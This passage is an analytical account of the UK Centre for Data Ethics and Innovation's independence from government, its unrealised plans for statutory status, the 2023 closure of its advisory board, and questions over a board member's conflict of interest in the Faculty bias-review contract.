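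Giving users more control was popular in the workshops but hard to do well. Privacy International (2019), a campaign group, had told the review that people often could not understand how companies collected, shared and used their data. More settings would not help much with that. The Centre supported a CMA proposal for a "fairness by design" duty. This would require platforms to present choices in ways that helped people make informed decisions, and the riskiest platforms to test their designs. The Centre also wanted the government to encourage "data intermediaries", organisations that would manage people's data across many services on their behalf. It admitted that earlier attempts had struggled commercially and that intermediaries could create new privacy risks.

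The review's influence is easier to trace in competition policy. The Centre submitted its report to the CMA as *Response to Interim Report* (2020), during the CMA's study of online platforms. The government later said that its Digital Markets Taskforce had drawn on the report's evidence when advising on a code of conduct for dominant technology companies. Ministers planned to use the code to make those companies give users clear information and fair default settings. In 2024 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gave the CMA power to impose conduct requirements on such companies.

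## Independence: the rules, the Faculty contract and what Sargeant said

Ministers could reject the Centre's advice, as they did with parts of the targeting review. It would have been more serious if the people affected by the advice could influence it before the Centre gave it. The government funded the Centre and agreed its work programme, and several board members, including Sargeant, worked for companies with an interest in its conclusions. The Centre therefore needed different safeguards to protect its independence from ministers and from industry.

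### The Centre's position inside DCMS

The Centre had no legal existence of its own, and its board was formally an advisory committee within DCMS. A Framework Agreement set out how the Centre and DCMS would work together. Centre staff and DCMS officials drafted it with help from Dame Patricia Hodgson and Dame Glenys Stacey, the board's two experienced regulators.

According to the CDEI minutes of 31 January 2019, the board was broadly content with the draft except for the six-month deadline for government replies, which members compared with three months for parliamentary select committees. Ministers still had to approve the draft. Members also wanted the Centre's strategy to use stronger language about its independence from government, but the minutes do not record who asked for this.

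Roger Taylor, the chair, told MPs five days later that the Secretary of State could ask for other work at any time, besides agreeing the yearly work programme (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). The Centre would then consider whether it could do something useful.

Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked how this protected the board's independence. Taylor replied that its independence depended on "the behaviour of the individuals" and on what they were willing to agree to until Parliament legislated. He thought a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the Centre's only power was to advise. He still thought it right to secure an advisory body's independence in law, and said he would criticise ministers publicly if they failed to act.

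Taylor had a point about the Centre's advice, because his board members had established careers elsewhere and could refuse to sign a report they disagreed with. But however determined they were, they could not guarantee the Centre's budget or its access to information. The Centre had £2.5 million for its first full year, and Taylor told the MPs he would be nervous if ministers tied future money too closely to particular projects.

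Darren Jones, a Labour MP, also asked what the Centre could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said it could only report the refusal. Jones then described academics who had tried to review the ethics of a police force's predictive software but received almost entirely redacted documents, because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. Taylor agreed that the Centre would need help from regulators with legal powers, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. He wanted to try voluntary cooperation before asking for such powers himself.

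### The plan for a statutory footing

The board had the planned Act of Parliament in mind from its first meeting, when members asked for the strategy to cover the "trajectory towards an independent statutory body", according to the CDEI minutes of December 2018. Jones had already tried and failed to put the Centre into the Data Protection Bill. Taylor hoped for progress early in 2020.

By April 2019 the planned Online Harms Bill looked like a possible opportunity. But the CDEI minutes for that month also note that officials would presume a statutory Centre should move out of London. The board objected that the Centre needed to stay near the people it worked with, and doubted that such a small employer would do much for another city's economy.

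In June the board discussed a draft paper on smart speakers, which needed information that only the manufacturers could provide. The CDEI minutes mention the paper as a possible example of why the Centre needed powers to obtain information. In July members told Erika Lewis, a DCMS official, that they would rather have the Centre included in a bill soon than wait for a later opportunity. Lewis said the department first needed a detailed proposal on the Centre's remit and powers, and suggested taking legal advice (CDEI minutes). According to the CDEI, by September the board was discussing what kind of public body the Centre might become and how to fund it outside central government. Sargeant attended all three meetings, but the minutes attribute no view on the subject to him.

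The pandemic then drew the Centre closer to the government. It lent staff to NHSX, the NHS technology unit, and supported the ethics board for the contact-tracing app. In May 2020 the Centre's own board discussed how to balance independence with closeness to government (CDEI minutes). In September it agreed to keep pursuing independence "in the medium term", according to the CDEI. This was less urgent than what members had told Lewis the year before.

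DCMS and the Centre next brought in consultants to clarify the Centre's role. When the consultants presented their early findings in January 2021, some members, unnamed in the CDEI minutes, argued for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, because it would have permanence and authority. Eight months later ministers instead announced the refreshed board, whose members had less responsibility than Sargeant and his colleagues had started with. Parliament passed the online harms legislation as the Online Safety Act 2023, which did not put the Centre on a statutory footing.

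There may never have been a single decision to abandon the plan, and ministers did not deprive the Centre of money. The CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) reported 46 staff, up from three in 2018, and an annual budget of £4.5 million. But more of its work now consisted of helping public bodies, including the Ministry of Defence and Police Scotland, with their own projects.

This created a different problem of independence, because a partner could present the Centre's involvement as approval. The board discussed the risk in November 2020, after hearing about a project with Bristol City Council. According to the CDEI minutes, members wanted stronger recommendations in the report to the council and thought the Centre should be prepared to advise a partner to stop a project.

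### The closure of the board

The government closed the advisory board on 9 September 2023. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that there was no public announcement. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said he had "strong suspicions" about the closure but that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*. A source at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over responsibility for the Centre earlier that year, replied that the members had served their full terms and engaged positively with the changes.

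Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* reported that the government planned to draw on a pool of outside experts instead. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation praised the board's contribution in a blog post later that month, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). The Centre itself continued inside DSIT, which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

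Sargeant had left before the closure, but it exposed the weakness in Taylor's answer to Ford. Good members could give frank advice without a statute, but they could not stop a minister from deciding that the government no longer needed a board. If Parliament had established the board by law, ministers would have had to go back to Parliament to abolish it.

### How members declared their interests

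Board meetings normally began with a request for members to declare any outside role or holding that could affect the meeting's business. Baroness Rock made the clearest declaration in January 2019, when she said she was a senior adviser to Instinctif Partners, a communications firm the Centre had hired to run a workshop. The CDEI minutes record this and note that she had taken no part in the procurement.

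The Centre also kept a register of interests. Staff were updating it in June 2019 and told members to expect a form, but the Centre did not publish it until 1 May 2020. The version still online dates from November 2022 and omits Sargeant, so it does not show what he had declared while the Centre was working with Faculty. The Centre did not publish a separate conflicts of interest policy until 28 October 2021, according to the policy's GOV.UK page. The policy covered perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

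### The Faculty contract

Faculty's contract to compare methods of reducing bias was worth £125,000, according to Contracts Finder (2020), the government's website for public contracts. The notice gives the award date as 19 March 2020, with work to run from 23 March to 12 June. The Centre wanted Faculty to concentrate on finance and recruitment.

The Centre used an open procedure, which allows any interested supplier to bid, and Faculty called it a competitive tender. The notice does not include the number of bidders or the reason Faculty won. The contract was worth about a twentieth of the Centre's 2019–20 budget, but it was a small part of Faculty's government business, which brought in at least £3 million between early 2018 and July 2020.

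It is unclear when the competition took place. According to the CDEI minutes of 30 April 2020, it was completed in 2019, which conflicts with the award date. The minutes are probably right about the competition, because the notice lists 19 March as both the closing date and the award date, which would have left no time to assess the bids. The notice also lists March 2020 as the publication date for the Centre's recommendations, before Faculty could have finished the research. The Centre may have chosen Faculty in 2019 and formally awarded the contract later.

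Sargeant's absence from the board meeting of 19 March is therefore weak evidence that he stayed out of the decision. He sent apologies, but the minutes give no reason and do not mention the contract. The minutes from this period show the following:

| CDEI minutes of | Sargeant | Interests declared | Business related to the bias review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2019 | Present | None | None recorded |
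| 23 January 2020 | Present | None | Draft recommendations |
| 19 March 2020 | Absent | None | Findings, tone and timing |
| 30 April 2020 | Present | None | Presentation by three Faculty staff |
| 27 May 2020 | Present | None | None recorded |
| 24 September 2020 | Present | Several new ones, not described | Key messages and publication |
| 26 November 2020 | Present | No new ones | Publication the next day |

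None of these minutes records a member staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. The most awkward case is the meeting of 30 April, where three of Sargeant's colleagues told the board about the scope and progress of their work. The minutes record no declared interests and do not mention him leaving the discussion.

If the register already listed Sargeant's job, he may have thought in good faith that he had nothing new to declare. The later minutes refer to "new" interests, which fits that reading. The board presumably knew where he worked, since the government had named his employer when it appointed him. But Rock had declared a specific contract between the Centre and her firm, and a similar sentence about Faculty would have shown the public how the Centre was handling the conflict.

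According to a later summary of a Guardian article of 12 July 2020, Faculty said that its executive on the Centre's board had recused himself from the decision to hire the company. This second-hand account omits when he withdrew and what he stayed out of. It is plausible, because Centre staff could have run the competition without him and board minutes would not necessarily mention his recusal. However, recusal from the hiring decision would not settle whether he should have joined the board's later discussions of Faculty's work.

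Sargeant's place on the bias review's steering group makes this more important. The minutes from 2020 do not list the group's members, so they don't show whether he was still on it when Faculty won the contract. The group could not approve spending, but a member could have learned before Faculty's rivals what research the staff needed. To rule out that advantage, the Centre would have had to exclude him from discussions of the research before it invited bids, as well as from the final choice. There is no evidence that he passed on information or tried to influence the award.

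The Guardian was examining Faculty's government work because the company had worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, and its chief executive's brother was an adviser in Downing Street. Faculty said it had strong procedures against conflicts of interest and won its government contracts through the proper processes. Those connections did not involve Sargeant, but they made it more important for the Centre to show that it had hired Faculty fairly.

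### Practitioners on the board

The Centre would have lost useful knowledge if it had kept people from AI companies off its board, although that would have been the simplest way to avoid such conflicts. Someone who sells AI systems knows what customers ask for and which safeguards they are likely to drop when money is short. Taylor told the MPs that he valued members "working directly on the frontline", and gave Adrian Weller and Kriti Sharma as examples.

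Academics can have conflicts of interest too. Weller and Luciano Floridi both had roles at the Alan Turing Institute, and Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Centre was considering how to use the Institute's expertise in auditing algorithms. If an ethics board excluded everyone whose employer might work with it, it would have few experts.

In December 2020, after the Centre had published the bias review, Faculty argued for long-term partnership between government and industry. It wrote that regulators often faced criticism for lacking technical expertise, while private companies probably had that expertise but "should not be allowed to independently set standards" for safety, ethics and fairness. Faculty had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sold such expertise, but it was right that neither side could easily set such standards alone.

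Under that arrangement, the public body has to be able to judge the company's work. In July 2019 Centre staff proposed a separate panel of technical experts, partly to avoid overburdening the board members with technical backgrounds. The board supported the idea and preferred to pay the panel's members, according to the CDEI minutes. Such a panel could assess a contractor's work without giving its members a say over the Centre's wider policy, though they would also need to declare their interests.

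Another argument against practitioners, apart from contracts, is that board members hear early which rules the government might adopt and may favour solutions their own industry can supply. The bias review recommended more testing of algorithms, which would create work for companies like Faculty. The Centre had good reasons for that advice regardless of who profited, and nothing suggests that Sargeant pushed for it on Faculty's behalf. But outsiders cannot check how far any member influenced the recommendations, because the minutes seldom record who argued for what.

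This is a good reason to keep practitioners on such a board but require them to disclose more. The Centre could have published Sargeant's interest in the contract, the date he withdrew from the procurement and whether he took part in later discussions of the results, while keeping its advice and the bids confidential.

In 2023 the government replaced the board with a pool of experts. This makes some conflicts of interest easier to avoid, because officials can choose an adviser with no stake in the subject. But it also lets them decide whom to ask and when, whereas a standing board can raise a subject they would rather avoid. The change may therefore increase the government's influence even if it reduces industry's.

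### Sargeant's public statements

Around the time of the board's launch, Taylor told Computer Weekly (*Roger Taylor, chair, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*) that the Centre's main objective was to make people feel they had some say in how society used data and AI. He worried that data protection law focused on individuals, when companies and governments gained much of their power by combining data about many people.

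No comparable statement by Sargeant has turned up. The announcement of his appointment quoted other people, and his biographies mention his board role but not his views on it. One, a speaker profile for a 2019 O'Reilly technology conference, lists him as a non-executive member of the Centre. He may have discussed the Centre in talks or interviews that are no longer easy to find.

The board's rules allowed members to speak publicly in other capacities, and to disagree with the Centre if they gave notice. Under a policy the board agreed in January 2019, staff could propose another member when Taylor could not accept a speaking invitation, and members were to tell staff about any invitation to represent the Centre. In June the board asked how staff would coordinate these invitations, and staff promised to send details. These rules made Taylor the Centre's usual public voice, but they do not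 explain why Sargeant left so little on the subject, since he could have written or spoken about it in his own name.
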